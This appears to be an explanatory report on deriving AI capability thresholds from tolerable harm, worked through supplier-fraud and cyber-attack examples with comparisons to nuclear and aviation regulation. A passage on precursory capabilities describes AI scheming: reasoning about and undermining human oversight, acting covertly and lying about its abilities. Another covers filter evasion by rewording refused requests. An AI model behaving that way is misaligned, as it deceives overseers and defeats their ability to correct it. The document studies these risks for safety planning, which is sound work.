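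These calculations assume that every criminal gets the AI system's full help. Murray and colleagues assume the same because, at the time of writing, determined attackers could get around most safeguards. They suggest that later versions could multiply the added harm by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. If safeguards blocked help with three-quarters of the fraud attempts, the added harm would fall from $80 million to $20 million.

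The 0.3 is the hardest number to justify. An uplift study could measure it, but such studies are expensive, apply only to the model tested and soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that any model can take, as their risk indicators. They order the tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten, and to estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that system would be to succeed at this step.

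The answers give a few points on a curve that links test results to probabilities, and analysts interpolate between them. The AI system in the question is hypothetical, so the developer can use the curve with a forecast score or a checkpoint's score. But the method depends on the tasks having a strict order of difficulty. A real model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one, and someone then has to decide where on the curve it belongs.

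### Asking the experts

Murray and colleagues elicit expert estimates with a protocol called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone, so that they don't all start from the most confident person's number. They each give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage for how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The experts then discuss their reasons at a workshop, led in this case by people with strong forecasting records. Afterwards they revise their estimates privately, without having to agree with the group.

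Elicitation provides a number where no measurement exists, along with written reasons that others can dispute. The number may still be wrong, and the process is slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 sets of estimates. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

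The nine experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between this distance and the width of the range for each expert, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

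For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the specialists with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. This made thousands of estimates feasible, but they are further removed from data on real attacks than the specialists' estimates.

### Combining uncertain estimates

If an expert puts the chance of passing the checks between 0.1 and 0.6, the added harm in the fraud example could be from nothing to $200 million. Suppose also that there are 1,000 to 4,000 attempts a year, and that each success costs $1 million to $4 million. Taking every low value gives a total harm of $10 million, and taking every high value gives $960 million. That range is too wide to be much use, and it is also misleading, because all three quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

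Monte Carlo simulation gives a more informative answer. For each uncertain quantity, analysts choose a distribution that fits an expert's estimates. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the expected harm, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts can then report the share of draws in which expected harm exceeds the tolerance, or the range that contains the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a draw from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next. If they mixed experts within a draw, one expert's pessimism would partly cancel another's optimism, and the range would look too narrow.

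Simulation also corrects a mistake that is easy to make with best guesses. For quantities with no fixed upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks a successful fraud most likely costs $2 million, but could cost as little as $1 million or as much as $15 million, the average is $4 million. Multiplying the most likely values would therefore give half the right answer. Unlikely high values matter because expected harm is an average over everything that might happen.

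The resulting range describes how unsure the experts are about the average harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Even if 95% of the draws fall below $300 million, actual damage could exceed that amount more often than one year in 20, and a single disastrous year could go far beyond it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

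Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and combine the results into a report card, with the assumptions and evidence behind each rating. Using bands loses detail, but it avoids drawing a precise curve through numbers that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the steps' average probabilities can also give the wrong result if the steps share a cause. Suppose half of the fraud attempts come from skilled groups, who persuade 36% of employees and have an 18% chance of getting a payment past the checks. For the other groups, these figures are 4% and 2%. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, so an analyst who multiplied them would still get a baseline of $40 million. But most attempts that reach the checks come from skilled groups, so the average chance of getting past the checks is 0.164 and the baseline should be $65.6 million.

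A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents such connections. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Here arrows would run from the group's skill to both the persuasion step and the checks. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Users can also reason from effects to causes. If investigators learn that a criminal has persuaded an employee, the probability that he belongs to a skilled group rises from 50% to 90%, and the network updates his chance of passing the checks.

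*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026 by a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends these networks for setting thresholds. It argues that they can combine tests, incident records and expert opinion, and that analysts can update them as evidence arrives. One way to update an expert's estimate is to treat it as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert puts the chance that an attempt succeeds at 0.3, and analysts give that estimate the weight of 20 cases, 6 of them successes. If investigators then record 30 real attempts with 2 successes, the new estimate is 8 out of 50, or 0.16. The weight is a matter of judgement, and with a weight of 200 cases the estimate would fall only to about 0.27.

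The Berkeley paper describes several uses for a finished network. Analysts could change one input at a time to see which affects the result most, and so find limits for quantities that developers can monitor earlier. They could also enter a hypothetical advance in AI ability, or a new defence, and see how close the risk would then be to an intolerable level. The paper uses phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages, as a case study in turning a general concern into measurable variables, but it does not propose a particular threshold.

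It also lists reasons for caution. Someone has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers, and security companies may overstate the threats their sales depend on. No data exist on intolerable outcomes from AI, so analysts can't test the network against them. The paper suggests less direct checks, such as whether the network would have predicted known incidents from information available beforehand. Researchers have built networks with little data in other fields, including one on ship collisions, where accidents are rare and much of the knowledge comes from experts.

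The paper presents Monte Carlo simulation as a weaker alternative to Bayesian networks because it typically needs historical data. Murray and colleagues avoid that need by taking their distributions from experts. They also combine the two methods, using a Bayesian network to record which quantities depend on which and a simulation to carry the uncertainty through the network. Their network is simple. For example, it has no arrow from an attack's chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

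A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post that summarises the method, similarly objected that the number of attacks might soar if they became very profitable, and that defenders who were losing a lot of money would improve their defences. Someone who replied accepted the point but doubted that asking experts directly for the total risk would help, since they would have to do the same reasoning in their heads, and they often disagree about what even a narrow question means.

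### Results for nine kinds of cyber attack

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Murray and colleagues based the steps on a public catalogue of attack methods with 14 categories, and measured all harm in dollars.

The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks as risk indicators and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model for scoring. They kept two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers then compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability: the best performance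 they had found by October 2025, which was 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both.

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. The estimates were higher still for a system that solved every benchmark task. To explain their estimates for sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts said that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a system able to complete the benchmark probably could.

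The phishing result depends on an indirect measurement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive people, so the estimates for steps that involve deception depend on guesses about how persuasive a system with a given hacking score would be. AI plausibly helps amateurs write better messages, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much.

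In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm appeared to fall. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall was probably a result of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, if a baseline cost has a most likely value of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $15 million, its average is $4 million. An estimate for AI-assisted attacks with the same most likely value but a range of $1 million to $3 million has an average of $2 million. Expected harm would then halve even though nobody had judged that AI made the typical attack less costly.

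Murray and colleagues also measured how much each part of the formula contributed to the changes. They compared logarithms, because the parts multiply. In the fraud example, attempts rise by half and the chance of success triples, so total harm rises 4.5 times. On this measure, the chance of success accounts for 73% of the increase and the number of attempts for 27%. The largest contributor varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A test programme that measured only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss much of the added harm.

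The team wanted to know whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets. For ransomware they found little sign of it, since the number of attackers targeting small companies rose but the number targeting large ones hardly changed. The results for infrastructure were mixed. AI increased the number of attackers more at large sites, but the number of successful attacks more at small ones.

The only comparison between human and simulated experts covers ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about 1/37 of the correct value. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the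 simulated one. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals may be systematically too low, since eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts. The human figures could also be too high, because there are no observed outcomes to check either set against.

The spread among the human experts is just as important. Their distribution was so lopsided that the average lay above the range containing the middle half of the results. At least three-quarters of the simulated draws were therefore below the average, which a small number of very large values had pulled up. The human experts' disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the advanced systems that a threshold would most need to cover. (They disagreed about probabilities to much the same extent at every level, perhaps because a probability can't exceed one.)

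Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and suggest that comparisons between scenarios are more useful. Some of their predictions may be testable. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI systems can complete BountyBench, and security companies should be able to notice a rise that large. The model would need revision if this rise didn't happen, but the cause of any rise would be uncertain because AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

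Even accurate figures for the nine scenarios would not add up to the total harm from AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each scenario had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate, and together they cover only some of the possible attacks. To compare the results with a tolerance for all cyber attacks, a developer has to either judge how much of the total harm the nine scenarios represent or set aside only part of the tolerance for them.

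## Backward analysis: from tolerable harm to a limit on an early test

In the fraud example, forward analysis gave an estimate of $80 million a year in added harm from the planned office assistant. Suppose the deciding body will accept only $40 million from this pathway. The developer then needs to know which score at a checkpoint months before release would indicate that the finished assistant will exceed that limit. To find that score, analysts can divide the total tolerance among the pathways, solve the risk model for the highest acceptable value of one step, translate that value into a score for the finished system, and calculate what earlier score would lead to it.

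### Dividing the tolerance among pathways

A tolerance usually covers many pathways, but each risk model describes only one, so the tolerance has to be divided among them. If the deciding body accepts a total of $100 million a year of added harm from the assistant, it might allow $40 million for supplier fraud, $30 million for phone scams against bank customers and $10 million for blackmail, and keep $20 million in reserve for pathways that nobody has listed. Without the reserve, harm from an unlisted pathway could push the total over the limit even if all the other estimates were correct.

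Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that developers divide among a model's abilities. A company that wants to improve its model's programming could allot a larger share to cyber attacks and accept less risk elsewhere. They suggest that experts guide the division, and that it reflect each ability's expected benefits and the company's priorities. Dividing by benefit is harder to justify when the people who benefit don't bear the risk, as is often the case here. Software companies would gain from a model that programs better, while hospitals might suffer the attacks.

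Dividing the tolerable harm equally among pathways is simple, but it gives a minor pathway a larger allowance than the harm it could cause. Dividing it in proportion to each pathway's forecast harm avoids this, but gives the most dangerous pathway the largest allowance, even if that pathway would be easy to make safer.

### Solving for one step

Analysts next have to decide which quantity in the fraud formula to limit.

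*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) recommends concentrating on abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. These abilities remove a bottleneck, take over the hardest part of the work or let attackers operate on a much larger scale. In one example, an official worries that software developers at power stations and similar sites might use AI to attack their employers. Help with programming or researching the target would matter little, because the developers can already program and already know the target. The official should test whether the AI system can help the developers move from one computer to another inside the network.

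By the same reasoning, the payment checks are the step to focus on in the fraud example. Criminals already reach the right employee half the time, so even perfect AI help with that step could at most double the harm. The checks stop nine payments in ten, so perfect help getting past them could multiply the harm by ten.

Adding the $40 million allowance to the $40 million baseline gives a limit of $80 million for total harm on this pathway. Multiplying the number of attempts, the probabilities of the first two steps and the harm per success gives 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $400 million. The highest acceptable probability of getting past the checks is therefore 80/400, or 0.2. The forward estimate for the assistant was 0.3, so the planned design would exceed the limit.

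With safeguards included, the calculation is:

highest step probability = (baseline harm + allowance ÷ share of added harm that safeguards miss) ÷ (attempts × other steps × harm per success)

If the risk model is a simulation or a Bayesian network, analysts usually can't rearrange it like this. They can run it forward with a series of input values and keep the highest one at which harm stays within the tolerance. This gives a clear answer only if harm rises steadily with the input. If harm fell at first and rose later, analysts would have to check the whole range, because lower values could fail even when a higher one passed.

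### From a probability to a checkpoint score

Testers can't measure in a laboratory how often real criminals would get past real companies' checks. They could measure how often the assistant manages to pass for a particular manager in a fixed set of test calls. Suppose that experts link the two with a straight line:

probability of getting past the checks = 0.1 + 0.3 × score

A score of 0 leaves the baseline unchanged, and a perfect score of 1 raises the probability to 0.4. To keep the probability at or below 0.2, the finished system may score at most 1/3.

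The limit depends on the shape of the line as well as its ends. The experts might think an unreliable imitation is nearly useless to a criminal, and put the probability at only 0.15 for a score of 0.5, rising to 0.4 for a perfect score. The limit would then be 0.6, even though the probabilities at scores of 0 and 1 are the same as before.

When experts disagree, a limit based on average harm can allow more harm than the deciding body would tolerate. Suppose half of them would replace the 0.3 in the formula with 0.1 and the other half with 0.5. The average is still 0.3, so the limit is still 1/3. But if the more pessimistic half is right, a system at that limit would add about $67 million of harm a year. To stay within $40 million on either view, the deciding body would have to set the limit at 0.2.

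Gekker and colleagues say that a capability threshold must be reasonably easy to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and allow experts who see the results to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They would much rather people argue about the threshold while designing the test than after seeing the score. A fixed set of calls with a fixed scoring rule would meet the conditions on measurement and agreement. Whether the score corresponds to the threat depends on where the experts draw the line.

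A company can also set a score limit without deriving it from a tolerable level of harm. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in OpenAI's policy about "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The policy attaches no probabilities to its descriptions of risk, so an outsider could check whether a model had exceeded the chosen score, but not whether that score was low enough.

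To set a limit for a checkpoint, the developer subtracts the improvement it expects between the checkpoint and release. If later training and tools will add 0.10 to the score, the checkpoint limit is 0.33 − 0.10, or about 0.23, before any safety margin. The developer can set a limit for each early unit in the same way. If 0.06 of the gain will come from tools, the limit for the finished model without tools is about 0.27. A forecast made before training already refers to the finished system, so the developer can compare it directly with 0.33. The limits for earlier units are only as reliable as the predicted gain, which is often the weakest part of the calculation.

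### One tolerance, many limits

The figure of 0.23 is correct only if AI changes nothing but the chance of getting past the checks and no safeguard stops any of the harm. The table shows how the limits change under other assumptions, with the allowance still at $40 million.

| Assumption | Highest chance of getting past the checks | Highest score for the finished system | Highest checkpoint score |
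|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attempts, no safeguards | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 2,500 attempts, no safeguards | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 attempts, no safeguards | 0.10 | 0 | None |
| 2,000 attempts, safeguards stop 60% of added harm | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 attempts, safeguards stop 60% of added harm | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If AI doubles the number of attempts, the extra frauds use up the whole allowance even if the success rate stays the same. The assistant must then give criminals no help with the checks, and no checkpoint could pass, because even one that scores zero is expected to reach 0.10 by release. If attempts rise by only a quarter, the checkpoint limit still falls by more than half. No test of the assistant measures the number of attempts.

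Safeguards, by contrast, raise the limit. If they stop 60% of the added harm, the unprotected system could add $100 million and still stay within the allowance, so the finished score may rise to 0.83. A developer who uses this higher limit at the checkpoint is relying on safeguards that may not exist yet. If a checkpoint scores 0.70 and the safeguards later turn out to be useless, the developer will have paid for a model far over the 0.33 limit that applies without safeguards.

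Many combinations of abilities also fit the same tolerance. Each row below gives a total harm of $80 million, with the chance of reaching the right employee fixed at 0.5 and the cost fixed at $2 million per fraud.

| Attempts a year | Persuade the employee | Get past the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.128 |

Each of the first three rows doubles one quantity and keeps the others at the baseline, so the doubled values should not be treated as three separate limits. A system that reached all three at once, with 4,000 attempts and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, would cause $320 million of harm. That exceeds the baseline by $280 million, which is seven times the allowance.

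The tolerance alone doesn't determine which combination to use, so the developer needs another rule. It could put the strictest limit on the ability that customers would miss least. For example, it could limit voice imitation more strictly than persuasive writing, because office workers want help with their writing but few need to imitate their manager's voice on the phone. It could instead limit the abilities its testers measure best and make cautious assumptions about the rest.

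Another option is to set no separate limits, put all the test results into the risk model together and compare the total with the tolerance. This makes full use of the tolerance, but nobody can say in advance which score on a single test would stop the project.

Combining the calculations can also help when one ability contributes to several pathways. In the fraud example, each 0.1 of score adds $12 million of harm from supplier fraud. Suppose it also adds $6 million through scams against bank customers, for which the allowance is $30 million. The $40 million allowance for supplier fraud limits the score to 0.33. At that score, bank scams add only $20 million, leaving $10 million of their allowance unused. If the deciding body merged the two allowances into one of $70 million, the score could rise to about 0.39. Supplier fraud would then cause more than $40 million of harm, which may be unacceptable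 if the tolerance was divided to protect particular victims.

### Pairing risk indicators with safeguards

Campos and colleagues set thresholds in pairs to handle the choice between limiting a model and protecting against it. If a risk indicator reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. A developer can fix any two of the risk tolerance, the indicator threshold and the safeguard level, then use the risk model to work out the third.

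For supplier fraud with an allowance of $40 million and no change in attempts, the pairs are:

| Score of the finished system | Added harm without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | $40 million | 0% |
| 0.50 | $60 million | 33% |
| 0.67 | $80 million | 50% |
| 1.00 | $120 million | 67% |

A developer can draw up such a table before training and prepare the safeguards that the forecast score will require. Campos and colleagues want most of this work done at the planning stage, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and a company under pressure to release a finished model may compromise. If a model reaches an indicator threshold and the company can't provide the matching safeguards, they say development must stop until it can. They also note that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so developers often have to limit the model's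 abilities to what existing safeguards can handle.

Their own example, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must reach level 3 on a published scale of protection against model theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They add that such links are still hard to establish with current methods. They wrote this in early 2025. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues reported that the best score on Cybench was about 93%, so the puzzles can no longer be used to measure how far a leading model exceeds the 60% threshold.

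The safeguard level needs as much care as the test score. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, how easily people can "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to do things its developer has tried to prevent. The results don't translate directly into the share of harm stopped. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of criminal requests, and a criminal who is refused rewords the request, up to ten tries in all. If the tries are independent, he gets through about 65% of the time, so the filter stops only about 35% of the harm. To stop 60%, it has to block about 95% of individual requests. The developer can test the filter early, and here backward analysis sets a minimum score for the filter rather than a maximum.

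The filter also does nothing if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter, so Campos and colleagues want a separate threshold for security against theft.

Anterola and colleagues used their model of cyber attacks to calculate how strong safeguards must be to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. Under their central assumptions, effective exposure to a leading model would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They call their inputs illustrative and treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, without claiming that any existing access scheme achieves it.

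### How nuclear regulators divided a tolerance

Regulators in other industries usually compare a risk estimate directly with a tolerance. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators less often use the tolerance to set technical requirements further up the chain, and name US nuclear regulation as an exception.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) urged it to state how safe a reactor should be. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners adopted two qualitative goals in 1986. One was that a nuclear plant should cause no significant additional risk to anyone's life or health. They supported the goals with two numerical objectives. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should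 be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor accident may add at most one in 2 million to nearby residents' annual risk of prompt death.

A limit on deaths within a mile of a nuclear plant is of little use to an engineer designing a pump. The NRC's advisory committee therefore proposed in 1987 that regulators arrange their goals in levels, with limits on earlier events at the levels below the health objectives.

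| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt death of a person living near the plant | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Large release, if the core melts | Less than 1 in 10 |
| Core melt | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

These limits don't multiply as neatly as the steps in the fraud example. A plant that only just met the two lowest limits could have a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the limit on large releases allows. To meet all the limits, it would need fewer core melts or a stronger containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material inside. The committee offered the 1-in-10 figure as a minimum.

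The committee had explained why it wanted separate limits in an earlier proposal, from 1980. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years, because the probabilities of earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures are so hard to calculate. It therefore proposed one limit on melting and another on what happens afterwards, rather than relying on a single tiny probability. An AI developer could similarly limit both a model's abilities and the failure rate of its safeguards. The two limits would provide less protection than multiplying them would suggest if the criminals who benefit most from the model are also the best at getting around its safeguards.

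A limit on releases is also convenient because it concerns only the plant, so engineers can use it without knowing how many people live nearby. Similarly, testers can apply capability thresholds without estimating the number of criminals.

The regulators were cautious about the derived numbers. The commissioners included the core-melt limit in a 1983 trial version of the policy but left it out in 1986. They later allowed their staff to derive limits on core damage and containment by dividing up the limit on large releases, but the NRC said in its guidance that the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. By 1997, staff were proposing to use two such limits in decisions about individual plants (NRC, 1997). One was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, and the other covered large early releases, which happen before people nearby can get away.

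The advisory committee also supported the principle that no single major issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical objective. Our invented example would break that rule because it gives 40% of the fraud tolerance to one pathway. A 10% cap leaves room for problems that nobody has thought of, but it would reduce the allowance for supplier fraud to $10 million and the highest score allowed for the finished system to about 0.08.

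The NRC applies its objectives to the mean of the estimated risk, which corresponds to the limit of 1/3 in the fraud example rather than the 0.2 that would satisfy the pessimistic experts. To allow for the uncertainty that the mean leaves out, its staff rely on defence in depth, or successive layers of protection. They kept this principle in a later framework for future plants, which also started from the health objectives and worked downward.

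### How aircraft designers divide a tolerance

US aviation guidance bases how often a failure may occur on how bad its effects would be. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration asks manufacturers to list possible failures of an aircraft's systems and classify each by its effects. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to the worst class, failures that would kill many people. A failure that could seriously or fatally injure a few people may occur about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that significantly reduces safety margins, possibly with injuries, about once in 100,000 hours.

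Each limit applies to one kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 100 possible failures that could each kill many people, and the probability of each was exactly at the limit, one of them would occur about once in 10 million flight hours. The overall risk therefore depends on the number of kinds of failure, just as the overall risk from AI depends on the number of pathways.

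Designers then work backward from the limit for each kind of failure to the parts that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control channels and can fly safely with either. If both are working at the start of an hour-long flight, each can be allowed to fail about once in 32,000 hours, because the chance of losing both during the flight is then about one in a billion. This calculation does not hold if the channels share a weakness. For example, if a single lightning strike disabled both channels once in a million hours, the pair would fail about a thousand times too often. The FAA therefore asks designers to look for common causes, and requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

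Designers can even derive an inspection schedule. A backup may fail without anyone noticing until the main system fails too. One method the FAA accepts is to multiply the backup's failure rate by the time it could stay broken unnoticed, and keep the result below 1 in 1,000. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, someone must check it at least every 100 hours.

The FAA regards the numbers as guidelines, and says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. For some equipment, such as emergency exits and slides, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a calculation, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out its probability. An AI regulator could also require a specific safeguard, regardless of the estimated harm, for pathways that are too varied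 to model.

### Why allocation is harder for AI

Aircraft designers and reactor engineers can test parts separately, and manufacturers can run hundreds of identical pumps until they break. An AI developer can't separate a neural network's abilities this way, and one round of training may improve both persuasion and voice imitation. Two abilities from the same network are therefore more like control channels that share a power supply than independent channels.

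Unlike a pump, criminals also change their behaviour in response to the safety analysis, because they look for whichever step has become easiest. If a developer limits voice imitation so that supplier fraud stays within its allowance, some criminals may turn to forged paperwork, which would change the values that the analyst held fixed for other steps and pathways. The developer also controls much less of the chain than a reactor's owner, who can strengthen both the cooling system and the containment. An AI company can't improve its customers' payment checks or train their staff.

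Both older industries also have trouble accounting for human behaviour. The NRC's advisers wanted a third limit, on how well people operated a plant, but in 1987 they had not worked out how to express it. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. Under its guidance, once specialists confirm that the crew will notice a warning and have time to respond, the analysis can assume that the response succeeds. Leaving human behaviour out of the calculation is reasonable when people are a backup for machines. In the fraud pathway, however, a human criminal chooses the target, an employee orders the payment and other people may check it, so leaving out human behaviour would leave almost nothing to calculate.

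For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A backward calculation that gives a score of 0.23 can show that a proposed limit of 0.70 needs safeguards to justify it, but it can't show that 0.23 is safe and 0.25 is not.

### Precursory capabilities

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a way to work back from a dangerous ability without putting numbers on the steps. They call the simpler skills an AI system must have before it can do something more advanced "precursory capabilities", an idea they adapted from the event trees used in nuclear safety. For example, a burglar who wants to empty a vault must be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. Before that, he must be able to hold the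 tools and find the vault by sight or touch.

Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead toward a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their main example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people intend. In the earliest zone, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals. It can then reason about people's oversight of it, and later about the need to undermine that oversight. Closer to the red line, it can achieve goals covertly and lie about its abilities, eventually even under strong oversight. The order is partly logical, since a system can't reason about undermining people's oversight unless it can reason about their ability to affect it. They offer the list as an illustration and expect researchers to fill in the missing steps.

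When Pistillo and Stix wrote, some companies already tested for simpler versions of dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, listed exploiting software flaws and deceiving people among the precursors of a model that could operate on its own. Pistillo and Stix object that the levels of ability in company thresholds need not be causally connected, and that each company chooses its own. They want companies to agree on a shared set and to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as an internal test detects it, even before release.

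In the fraud example, to pass for a manager on the phone, an assistant must hold a conversation in real time, copy a voice from a short recording, and answer unexpected questions in character. If a checkpoint can't hold a real-time conversation, the developer can conclude without a formula that it can't yet commit this fraud. If it can do everything except answer unexpected questions, the developer has a warning that the final ability may be close.

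A missing precursor is stronger evidence than one that is present, because a system that lacks a truly necessary skill can't have the dangerous ability. Many necessary skills are also needed for harmless work, so a company that flagged every model able to hold a conversation would flag every voice assistant. The list can also be wrong about what is necessary. For example, an assistant that can't copy voices might connect to another company's software that can. A missing skill is therefore weaker evidence about an early unit if later tools could supply it.

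The zones also don't show how much time or training separates one skill from the next, or how much harm will follow. Two models in the same zone could differ greatly in how often they succeed, and only a score would show this. Someone also has to decide where the red line goes, which still requires deciding how much harm is tolerable.

The numerical approach handles these questions better when the pathway resembles something that already happens, such as fraud, because analysts have a baseline. A developer could combine the two approaches, using precursors to decide when to begin expensive tests and a score limit to decide when to stop training. Nobody has a yearly number of attempts or a usual success rate for scheming, so an ordered list of warning signs may be the most anyone can derive for now.

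## A published attempt to derive thresholds for cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the differently worded thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic into common ones that outsiders could check. They used expected harm for cyber attacks and biological weapons, and the speed of AI progress for automated AI research. They produced an estimate of harm only for cyber attacks, and the cyber threshold they proposed does not depend on that estimate.

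### Three companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, DeepMind's describes the harm that follows, and Anthropic's policy had none. In April 2026, OpenAI classified its GPT-5.5 model as "High", added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack and, according to Anterola and colleagues, also met OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's policy did not require any response.

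Anterola and colleagues put such models on one scale by estimating how much harm each would add per year if its developer released it in different ways. They compare the result with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. The law applies that figure to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough guide to size. A model that enabled 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each would reach $1 billion without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

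### The cyber calculation

The baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. This includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses to businesses, and $100 billion spent on prevention. The business figure starts from a British government survey, which implies that the average business loses about $726 from its worst incident of the year. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to cover other incidents, which they describe as a subjective judgement. They then multiply by 1.4 million businesses and scale up to include the public sector and then the rest of the world.

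The figure for individuals comes from an American survey of six kinds of cybercrime. The calculation assumes that these made up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals, which was their share of complaints to the FBI in 2019. If the share were 14%, as Lukosiute and colleagues give for 2024, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion. They put the 90% confidence interval for total losses at $100 billion to $1 trillion.

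Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. For each one, they estimate how many extra attacks a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause and how often those attacks would succeed:

added harm = existing attempts × proportional increase in attempts × success rate of the extra attempts × harm per success

For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. The model adds 20% more attempts, 12% of which succeed, adding $19.2 billion in losses. The table groups the ten pathways by type of attack.

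| Pathways | Existing harm | Increase in attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | 15–20% | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, and ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | 10–15% | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | 10% | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations, software suppliers and critical infrastructure, and at national scale | $90 billion | 2–5% | $0.25 billion |
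| Total | $500 billion | | $67.9 billion |

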